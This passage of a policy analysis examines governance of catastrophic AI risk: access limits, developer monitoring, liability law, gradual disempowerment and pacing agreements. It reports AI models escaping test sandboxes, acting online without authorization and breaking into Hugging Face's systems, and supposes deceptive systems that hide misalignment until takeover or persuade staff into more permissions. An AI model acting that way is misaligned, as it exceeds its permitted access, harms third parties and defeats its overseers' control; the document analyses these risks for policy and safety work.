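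The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission went further in December 2025 by proposing a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen. The proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. A duty on suppliers fits the scenario better than a condition on federal research grants, since a group planning an attack is unlikely to depend on such a grant.

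### What a deployed system may reach

Limits on users address danger that comes from people. When the danger comes from the AI system itself, the relevant controls are those on what the system can access. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, plots the 12 concrete scenarios from its review by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). It uses economic damage as a proxy for both and derives three degrees of loss of control.

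| Degree | Damage | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Below the level at which US agencies count an event as national | Relatively easy |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible |
| Strict loss of control | Human extinction | Impossible |

The scale helps officials avoid treating every misbehaving chatbot as a catastrophe, but its weakness is that it uses economic damage as a proxy for severity. An AI system that had quietly copied itself to hundreds of rented servers might be almost impossible to remove and yet have caused no economic damage so far. It would count as a minor deviation on the scale when action would help most.

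Stix and colleagues propose limits on a system's *deployment context* (its task and setting), its *affordances* (the resources and opportunities the setting offers) and its *permissions* (what it may do with them). If a utility uses AI to plan maintenance, the context is the power grid, a connection to the control software is an affordance, and the right to switch off a line without asking is a permission.

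The utility would first decide whether the context is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to other systems. It would then ask whether the AI needs the connection, since a daily copy of the data may be enough to plan maintenance. If the AI does need the connection, the utility would grant only the permissions the job requires, and weigh any time saved against the loss of human oversight. Staff would also need training, because a more advanced system might persuade them to grant it more permissions.

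The main advantage of these limits is that they don't require anyone to know what goals an AI system has. They also work against ordinary malfunctions. But Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military pressure to widen systems' permissions until society reaches a "state of vulnerability," in which one misaligned or faulty system could cause a disaster. Somebody would therefore have to keep the limits in force indefinitely. For a utility, that could be its existing regulator.

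### Inside the developer

The loss-of-control scenario begins in a company's own research department, before the company releases anything. Stix and colleagues include AI research among their high-stakes contexts, so their limits apply there in principle, but the developer itself grants the permissions, benefits from them and checks them.

Withholding a model from the public doesn't stop its developer from using it internally. While Mythos Preview was unavailable for general use, Anthropic used it heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic tasks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the company had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of this kind. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that by August the company had an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and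 that its risk report for that month included a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A law that takes effect only at release, such as a requirement for approval beforehand, would not cover this internal use.

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 tested limits on reach. They happened during cybersecurity tests, for which developers deliberately remove some safeguards.

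| Incident | How the models got access | Would tighter permissions have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models entered real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment | Someone had left the internet connection open by mistake | Yes, if anyone had checked the settings |
| Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a UK AI Security Institute test | The testers had deliberately given it internet access | Only if the test could have run offline |
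| OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment | They used a software flaw that nobody knew about | No, because nobody had granted the access |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that models also broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal OpenAI test. None of these incidents did damage on a national scale, so they would presumably count as deviations. The OpenAI case is still the most serious challenge to the Playbook's approach, because limits on permissions work only if a system can't gain access it wasn't given, and models that excel at finding software flaws are the most likely to gain it.

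A developer can respond with several barriers instead of one. Anthropic admitted it had largely relied on the test environment's configuration. It has since added a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's new tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if the alert isn't resolved in that time. Both companies also paused some training for a few weeks.

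Automated research is harder to contain than a test. A system that designs its successor has to edit training code and start experiments, so a company can't withhold those permissions without giving up the project. The company can withhold others, such as permission to change the monitoring software, copy weights to another machine or start a large training run without human approval. These limits would have to hold even if the system were looking for ways around them, because tests may not reveal whether it is. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

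The limits can thus hold inside a developer for some time, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do. California's duty to report critical safety incidents applies only after something has gone wrong. In the loss-of-control scenario, the outside inspectors who check how much research a company has automated would also need the power to examine what its internal systems are allowed to access, and to try to break those limits, before the systems take over the research.

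## When a scenario points to liability

Inspectors are useful only if they have the power and staff to look inside a company. Liability requires less of officials, because victims can sue after the harm. A developer that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if nobody in government understands its models.

### How the threat of a lawsuit prevents harm

Under *negligence*, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and this failure caused the harm. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, takes this approach. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes the bill's standard as "failure to exercise reasonable care". Under *strict liability*, a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

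Suppose a weakness in a model's safeguards has a 5 percent chance of leading to $100 million in damage, and a $2 million repair would cut that chance to 1 percent.

| Developer's choice | Cost of the repair | Expected damages under negligence | Expected damages under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | $2 million | None, because it took reasonable care | $1 million |
| No repair | None | $5 million | $5 million |

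The repair is the cheaper choice under both rules. But under negligence, victims have to prove that a careful developer would have made the repair, which is hard when only the developer knows how its safeguards work. Under strict liability, they only have to prove that the model caused the harm. The developer also keeps paying for the remaining 1 percent, so it has a reason to look for a better repair or offer fewer risky products.

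US courts apply strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting, which stay dangerous even when people take every reasonable precaution. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that courts should put advanced AI in the same category because it creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

### Shavell's four considerations

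In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation.

| Consideration | Favors liability | Favors regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than officials do | Officials know more |
| Ability to pay | The company could pay for any harm it might cause | The harm could exceed its assets |
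| Escaping suit | Victims can find out who harmed them and prove it | The harm is widely spread, delayed or hard to trace |
| Running costs | Supervision would be expensive and lawsuits rare | Supervision is cheap |

Developers know more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability. But they don't know everything that matters, as Anthropic found when its audits missed serious misalignment. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls after-the-fact liability inadequate on its own and "in certain respects perverse," and stresses that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. Negligence law could discourage them from looking, because a company that studies a danger creates records that victims can later use to show it knew.

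The next two considerations mostly favor regulation. The break-in at Hugging Face shows how a company could escape suit. According to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites, OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A victim with fewer security experts might never have learned whom to sue. Proof can be a problem even when everyone knows which company was involved. The European Union's updated Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but according to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, most claimants still have little hope of proving that an AI system caused their loss.

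Enforcing liability through the courts costs little until somebody gets hurt, whereas an agency needs funding every year. This usually favors liability, but the saving is small if the agency supervises only a handful of frontier developers.

Shavell concluded that societies often do best with both liability and regulation, since each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. For AI catastrophes, the biggest weakness of liability is the company's inability to pay.

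### A company can lose only what it owns

The following figures are illustrative. A 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage is an expected harm of

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

A firm with $100 billion in assets can't pay more than that, however much a court awards. It therefore expects to pay at most

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million,

which is a tenth of the expected harm. The larger the possible catastrophe, the smaller the share the firm has to worry about.

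| Damage, at a chance of 1 in 1,000 | Expected harm | Most the firm expects to pay | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 million | $50 million | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million | 1% |
| Human extinction | Beyond any sum | Nothing, because no court remains | 0% |

Suppose the firm could remove the $1 trillion risk by spending $300 million on safety. Society would avoid $1 billion in expected harm, so the money would be well spent. The firm would avoid only $100 million in expected payments, so it would save money by leaving the risk in place.

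Lawyers call a company in this position *judgment-proof*. The problem is worse for small developers. One with $1 billion in assets expects to pay at most $1 million, or a thousandth of the expected harm. A large company could limit its liability in the same way by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary that owns very little.

### Weil's proposal: punish the near miss

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Gabriel Weil, proposes a way for tort law, under which people sue for injuries, to address catastrophes so large that nobody could collect the damages. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil calls the risk of such a catastrophe uninsurable and distinguishes it from insurable risks, which ordinary damages can cover. He wants courts to make a company pay for uninsurable risks earlier, when a related but smaller accident happens and the company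 still has the money.

Under the proposal, developers would be strictly liable and would need liability insurance before training or deploying advanced systems. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* explains that the required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. After a near miss, a court could add *punitive damages*, a sum on top of the victim's actual loss, to reflect the catastrophe the developer had risked. Some of this money would go into an AI safety fund. Legislatures would announce the rules in advance, since a penalty deters only companies that expect it.

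The previous example shows how large the punitive damages would have to be. The firm's conduct creates $1 billion in expected harm, but it expects to pay only $100 million, so $900 million is missing. Suppose the same conduct could also cause a smaller accident with $50 million in damage. To make up the difference, the punitive damages must equal

$900 million ÷ chance of the smaller accident.

| Chance of the smaller accident | Punitive damages needed | Can the firm pay? |
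|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $9 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $90 billion | Only just |
| 1 in 1,000 | $900 billion | No |

The method therefore requires warnings to be much more common than catastrophes. In a post for LawAI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce such warnings. One example would be a deceptive AI system that behaves well until it can take over.

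American law is another obstacle. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which summarizes the proposal, acknowledges that current law greatly limits punitive damages and that courts or legislatures would have to change it. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's loss. For a $50 million loss, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $450 million, a twentieth of the $9 billion needed in the most favorable row of the table.

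The Hugging Face break-in is close to the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. The data reportedly taken was harmless, mainly the answers to a test of hacking skill, so ordinary damages would probably be small. To set punitive damages, a jury would have to estimate how likely the same fault was to cause a catastrophe. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 would justify an award ten times as large as an estimate of 1 in 10,000 would, and no record of past catastrophes could show which estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on such numbers is even stronger here, because the court would be taking billions of dollars from one company.

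Companies might also learn to avoid the accidents without reducing the danger. If developers ran every security test offline, their models would break into fewer outside systems during testing, but the models would be just as prone to do so once deployed. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes making the award depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm also reduces the large risk. This is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate a second number.

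Compulsory insurance would help sooner, because the developer pays the premium before any accident. If the firm in the example had to buy $100 billion in cover at a fair price, it would pay a premium of $100 million and still have its own $100 billion at stake. It would then bear a fifth of the expected harm instead of a tenth. An insurer that can lose $100 billion also has reason to inspect the firm and charge less for better safeguards. However, no insurer can cover extinction. Some official also has to set the amount of cover and stop developers that don't have it, so this part of the proposal works much like a license.

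Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a different objection to strict liability. Even if strict liability reduces accidents, it could leave the people it protects worse off by raising their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. This objection matters for everyday harms such as faulty medical advice, but it is weaker if strict liability applies only to catastrophes, because ordinary insurance wouldn't cover most of the loss anyway.

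### Liability in a race between developers

In its post on scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project objects that liability does nothing at the moment when it matters most. Its example is set in the world of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 to make its research 50 times faster but isn't sure whether Agent-4 shares its goals. DeepCent, a Chinese competitor, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it continues, but shutting Agent-4 down would give DeepCent the lead. The AI Futures Project can't write a plausible next step in which OpenBrain stops because Congress passed a liability law the year before.

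Some rough figures support the objection. If OpenBrain owned $100 billion and saw a 10 percent chance of disaster, it would expect to pay at most $10 billion in damages, which is little to a company that thinks the winner will earn trillions. If the disaster destroyed the company, OpenBrain would lose those assets without any lawsuit, so liability would give it no further reason to be careful. Court cases also take years, which makes them a more distant threat to OpenBrain than DeepCent, which is two months behind.

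Weil largely agrees about races between AI developers. He writes for LawAI that one company's actions could prompt the leading developers to move faster and take less care, and that holding that company liable for harm from the resulting race would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

The AI Futures Project accepts two defenses of liability, within limits. The first is that if the main danger is misuse, courts will probably still exist afterward and can make the developer pay. The second is that liability may be worth having as part of a larger plan, for example because it prevented some risky public releases earlier in the scenario. The team criticizes people who fear a race toward misaligned AI but propose liability anyway. Kokotajlo acted on this view in September, when he testified at a Senate hearing largely about liability and made two recommendations, neither about liability.

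The objection is convincing for the last stage of a race but doesn't count against liability for earlier harms. Companies make many decisions about safeguards, testing and security long before they face OpenBrain's dilemma, and the threat of a lawsuit can influence those decisions.

### What lawmakers have done

The best-known attempt to hold developers liable for catastrophes was California's Senate Bill 1047. In its final form, it required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harms," which included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could sue if a violation caused harm or created an imminent risk to public safety. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent after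 that, in addition to damages. The power to sue over an imminent risk was valuable because it let the state act before a harm too large for any company to pay for. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, relies on disclosure and on fines of up to $1 million per violation.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make liability easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after this year's incidents, which raised the question of who is responsible when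 a system causes harm during testing, before commercial release.

Liability has unusual political support in the United States because some officials see it as a substitute for regulation. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, consider existing liability law more effective than new rules. Legal experts told her that existing law may be too weak to replace regulation. Few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent acts on its own, or how careful a developer has to be. A developer can also blame its customer, whose instructions shape what the agent does.

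In June, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The ruling shows that a court may treat a model's output as the company's own statement, but the case concerned false information rather than an agent that attacks someone.

Several members of Congress want to fill these gaps by statute. Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced the bill, which covers both criminal and civil liability for hacking. Law professor Paul Ohm said at Hawley's hearing that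 hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders, and the bill's criminal part addresses this problem. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. The bill's recklessness standard is much harder for victims to meet than strict liability, since recklessness normally means the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, published in December 2026, contains the clause closest to the loss-of-control scenario. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that the clause would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A third party such as Hugging Face has no contract with the developer, so it never agreed to terms that limit its right to sue. The clause would also settle whether the developer or the user pays, at least when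 the model does something nobody asked for. The sponsors' November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentioned civil penalties and emergency powers but not this clause.

The draft has a serious timing problem because most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passes. If the liability clause is among them and Congress passed the bill in January 2027, victims could not use the clause until July 2028. Kokotajlo gives about even odds that companies will have automated their research by the end of 2028.

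| Proposal | What it would change | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate, 2025) | Classifies AI systems as products and creates a federal right to sue | Introduced |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill (US Senate, 2026) | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Introduced |
| CLAIM Act (US House, 2026) | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft |
| SAFE AI Act (US House, 2026) | Liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |
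| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Shields some developers from liability for critical harms | Introduced |

Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a duty of care that a group of senators has considered. Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps, so officials could check compliance before any harm occurs.

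The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), by contrast, would protect a developer from liability if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This can reward openness, but it also removes the penalty for ordinary carelessness. A developer that published a good protocol but followed it sloppily might owe nothing to the victims of a blackout.

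A model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, is the strictest of these texts. Victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove negligence or a defect. According to the group's summary, developers also could not force victims into private arbitration or pass the cost to their customers by contract, and victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury. These terms would make it much harder for developers to escape a lawsuit, but they can't make a developer pay more than it owns.

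### Liability in the three running examples

| Consideration | Misuse scenario | Loss-of-control scenario | Gradual scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows most about the risk | The developer, about its safeguards; the utilities, about their networks | The developer, but perhaps nobody knows the systems' real goals | No single company |
| Ability to pay | The attackers have none; the developer could pay part | None at the scale of the harm | Each firm causes only a tiny part |
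| Escaping suit | Hard if records link the attack to a hosted model | Easy, since courts may no longer have power over anyone | Easy, since replacing workers is legal |
| Running costs | Low until an attack happens | Low, but a lawsuit afterward would come too late | High, with millions of small disputes |

The misuse scenario points to liability most clearly. Suing the five attackers would be pointless because they could never pay for a regional blackout, so the useful defendants are the developer that rented them the model and the utilities that left the flaw open. Each could have prevented the attack at a reasonable cost. The damage might exceed what they own, but even a partial payment could be large enough to justify better safeguards and faster repairs. The law would have to require developers to keep records of use, since victims otherwise couldn't prove which model the attackers used.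 If the group downloaded an open-weight model from a foreign developer, the utilities might be the only defendants worth suing.

The SAFE AI Act's clause probably wouldn't help here, because the model does what its users intend. A duty of reasonable care like the one in Senate Bill 1047 fits better, because it covers a developer whose weak safeguards let the attackers succeed.

In the loss-of-control scenario, liability is useful only for early accidents. The SAFE AI Act's clause would make a developer pay when its agents break into someone else's systems, giving it a reason to find out why they did. Lawsuits are too slow once the company has handed its research to AI systems, and after a permanent loss of control there may be nobody to bring one. Compulsory insurance is the exception, because a law could require cover before a company automates its research. If no insurer would sell it,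 the company would have to wait unless Congress waived the rule.

The gradual scenario doesn't imply liability. An accountant who loses a job to AI has usually suffered no legal wrong, and no court could calculate how much one employer contributed to the decline of human influence. A legislature could tax or restrict replacing workers with AI, but it would have to choose that policy openly rather than leave it to judges.

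## When a scenario has no single control point

Controls on compute, access and liability do little in the gradual scenario. Even a careful author may find no step in it that officials could block, because nobody causes the danger alone. Races between developers or states raise a related difficulty, since each participant could stop but expects to lose if it stops first.

### Losing influence without an attacker

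*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilization even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The paper examines the economy, culture and the state. These systems currently serve human interests fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content.

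AI could end the dependence of firms and governments on people. If a firm cuts its costs by replacing staff with AI, its competitors have to follow, and each step looks sensible to whoever takes it. Once machines do most of the work, households no longer get most of their income from wages, and their spending has less influence on what firms produce. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. If it also automates its police and army, it no longer has to worry about officers and soldiers refusing orders.

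Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a precedent, because they live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway found oil and remained a democracy, so strong institutions built beforehand may offer some protection. Owning shares in AI companies may not be enough, since the English landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution rich and powerful and still lost ground to entrepreneurs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled before AI could do most jobs, employers and states would still need people, and these scenarios would lose their main premise.

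Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to correct the economy, or the economy to correct the state, can backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This replaces the lost wages but moves the problem from the economy to politics, because citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They still think people can intervene, and they sort the possible measures into four groups.

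| Group | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the loss of influence | Tracking AI's share of GDP, or the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes | Few reference points exist for how much influence people should have |
| Limiting AI's influence | Required human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI owning assets, taxes on AI revenue | Firms and countries gain by avoiding the limits |
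| Strengthening people's influence | Faster democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests | More direct democracy could make the state more vulnerable to harmful cultural change |
| Aligning whole systems | Basic research on how societies of people and AI could keep serving people | Nobody has a convincing picture of the goal |

The second group comes closest to policy levers. For example, a legislature could tax AI revenue above a set amount, which specifies the actor, the legal power and the trigger. But Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind the others. A stopgap can still be useful if people use the time to find something better.

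### Why all five tests fail

To pass the first two tests, a step must be hard to avoid and controlled by few parties. If a law required human accountants, firms could buy accounting services from abroad, or pay one person to sign whatever the AI produces. And millions of employers, officials and consumers make the decisions to replace people. Dividing the story into smaller steps, which helps with a vague takeover scenario, only produces more steps of the same kind.

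Outsiders also can't see a gradual loss of influence the way they can see a layoff. The economy may grow quickly throughout, and ministers may still sign every law while AI systems draft the text and advise them on what to pass. Better statistics could make the change easier to see, but they wouldn't give anyone a way to stop it.

No single body has power over the whole process. Legislatures have power over taxes, employment and elections, but the state is one of the systems that may stop serving people, so a parliament could lose the motive to act even if it kept every legal power it needs.

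The scenario fails the last test, whether anyone can act before the harm is irreversible, because nobody knows when that point comes. Kulveit and colleagues list these tipping points among the open research questions. Acting early means giving up real benefits to prevent a danger that few voters can see. By the time the danger is obvious, a strike may no longer worry employers.

### When nobody gains by stopping alone

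A race to build advanced AI involves far fewer parties. Each developer has an obvious place to stop, before it starts its next training run, but no reason to stop alone. Anthropic apparently agrees, since Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes a company statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

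A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) explains the reasoning with rough numbers. A company might think that AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the company moves quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival does. The table shows the chance of a good outcome as the company sees it, and adds two invented figures for the cases in which both race and both slow down.

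| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | 70% | 80% |
| Company slows down | 60% | 90% |

The company improves the odds by racing if its rival races, but should slow down if its rival does. Both would prefer that both slow down, but neither will go first unless it can check that the other is following. Profit makes the problem harder, because if leading the market is worth more to the company than ten percentage points of safety, it will race whatever the rival does. A deal then needs penalties as well as checks.

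### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic recently slowed down slightly on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

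The AI Futures Project's model suggests a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic has postponed a training run but hasn't stopped its research. Staff and existing models can keep running experiments and finding better methods, which the delayed run can then use.

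A much simpler calculation than the team's shows how 42 days can shrink so far. Suppose the next model would make Anthropic's research 6 percent faster. During the delay, the company still does 42 days of research at the old speed. With the new model, the same work would have taken

42 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 39.6 days,

so the delay costs about 2.4 days of progress. If the next model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would cost 21 days. A pause therefore achieves more once AI does much of the research, but by then a company in a race also gives up more by pausing.

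Lifland expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model for AI research. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants a law that would start with 60 to 90 days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of capping the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
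|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively | Lifland |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year until AI progress speeds up explosively | Larsen and Dean |

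The waits achieve more than the single delay because they apply to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Their results roughly agree with Lifland's, but they also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is little evidence that the model is right. Lifland describes the estimates for waiting periods as highly uncertain.

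The number of days gained is also an incomplete measure of Anthropic's decision. Spending the six weeks making its weights harder to steal could be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on schedule. But outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

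Amodei hopes that other companies will copy good practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top." When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few of them do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to race as well. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can exert some of this influence without leading. The method probably works for practices that demand little of a company. A delay of several years is different because Anthropic would lose the lead that gives its example much of its force.

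### Slowing one country

A government can slow all its companies at once, which leaves only the race with other countries. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies learn by distilling American models and could steal American methods. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy.

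Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes the stronger claim that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a research lead of a few months matters less. He estimates that a leading US company, with roughly 3.5 times the compute of an equally able Chinese counterpart, could do research about 1.9 times as fast. The United States could therefore use up some of its research lead to improve safety and still keep pace. He adds that rushing can itself slow a company down, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

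If Parrack is right, the United States loses much less by slowing down first than the race argument implies. But his case depends on export controls, and it is weaker if China pools its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. It also applies to a slowdown that the United States could reverse if China caught up. Larsen and Dean think even the extra year their cap would provide is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable.

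### Plan A and its assumptions

The AI Futures Project's preferred durable agreement is Plan A, the deal in *AI 2040*. Lifland says the team wants an agreement with China because the United States can't manage a long enough slowdown alone. He doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, so a slowdown would have to last many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

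In the story, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public. Governments can then see what developers are doing and enforce limits, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The AI Futures Project wants this partly because it fears one small group could otherwise control the only superintelligent AI systems. The deal also includes "mutually assured compute destruction," meaning each side could destroy the other's computing power.

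These terms address both problems in the race between two companies. Inspections let each side check that the other is slowing down, and open research reduces the reward for racing because a developer can't keep its discoveries to itself. The deal will hold only if both governments prefer a shared slowdown to a chance of winning, and if inspectors can find a secret project before it gets far. The team doesn't take success on these points for granted, and has written separate supplements on covert projects, verification and the possible decline of the deal.

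Open research may make inspection harder. If everyone can read about more efficient methods, a secret project needs fewer chips. At a threefold improvement each year, the compute required for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 177,000 over the 11 years of the deal. Progress would presumably be slower under the deal, but inspectors would still have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. Publication could also help the attackers in the misuse scenario, who would benefit from cheaper models without having to steal secrets.

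The deal may also start too late. It begins in 2029, and Kokotajlo gave about even odds in the Senate that companies would automate their research before then. The team replies, in effect, that a concrete story needs concrete dates. It wants governments to act soon because it doesn't know how much time remains.

Amodei rejects a pause altogether as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks companies can build AI safely. He also stresses the harm of waiting. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. A delay until 2040 could mean many such deaths if superintelligent AI would have found cures sooner.

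Amodei's objection to stopping applies only partly to Plan A, which slows AI development but still lets companies improve their models. He also favors coordinating with China on AI safety while maintaining export controls. The disagreement is mainly about how long safety research will take. Someone who expects a solution within two years would see little reason to wait until 2040. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing to China.

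### Measures for several futures

Governments can also choose measures that would help in many futures, without first deciding which future to expect. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, did this for Europe in *AI Preparedness*, which recommends 20 options from a longlist of more than 40. Evaluators judged each option's urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance in five futures. They also stated how confident they were in recommending each one and voted for their ten favorites. If three or more evaluators saw a serious downside to an option in a particular future, CFG flagged it as potentially controversial.

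One option is a unified European capital market, which would make it easier for AI companies to raise money. CFG rates it as very urgent, hard to implement and politically difficult. Its value depends on which future occurs.

| Future | What happens | Value of a unified capital market |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI progress slows | Valuable, but less urgent |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate | Critical |
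| Arms Race | The United States and China compete | Critical |
| Diplomacy | An incident or strong evidence of danger leads to cooperation | Important |
| Takeoff | AI automates its own development | Essential |

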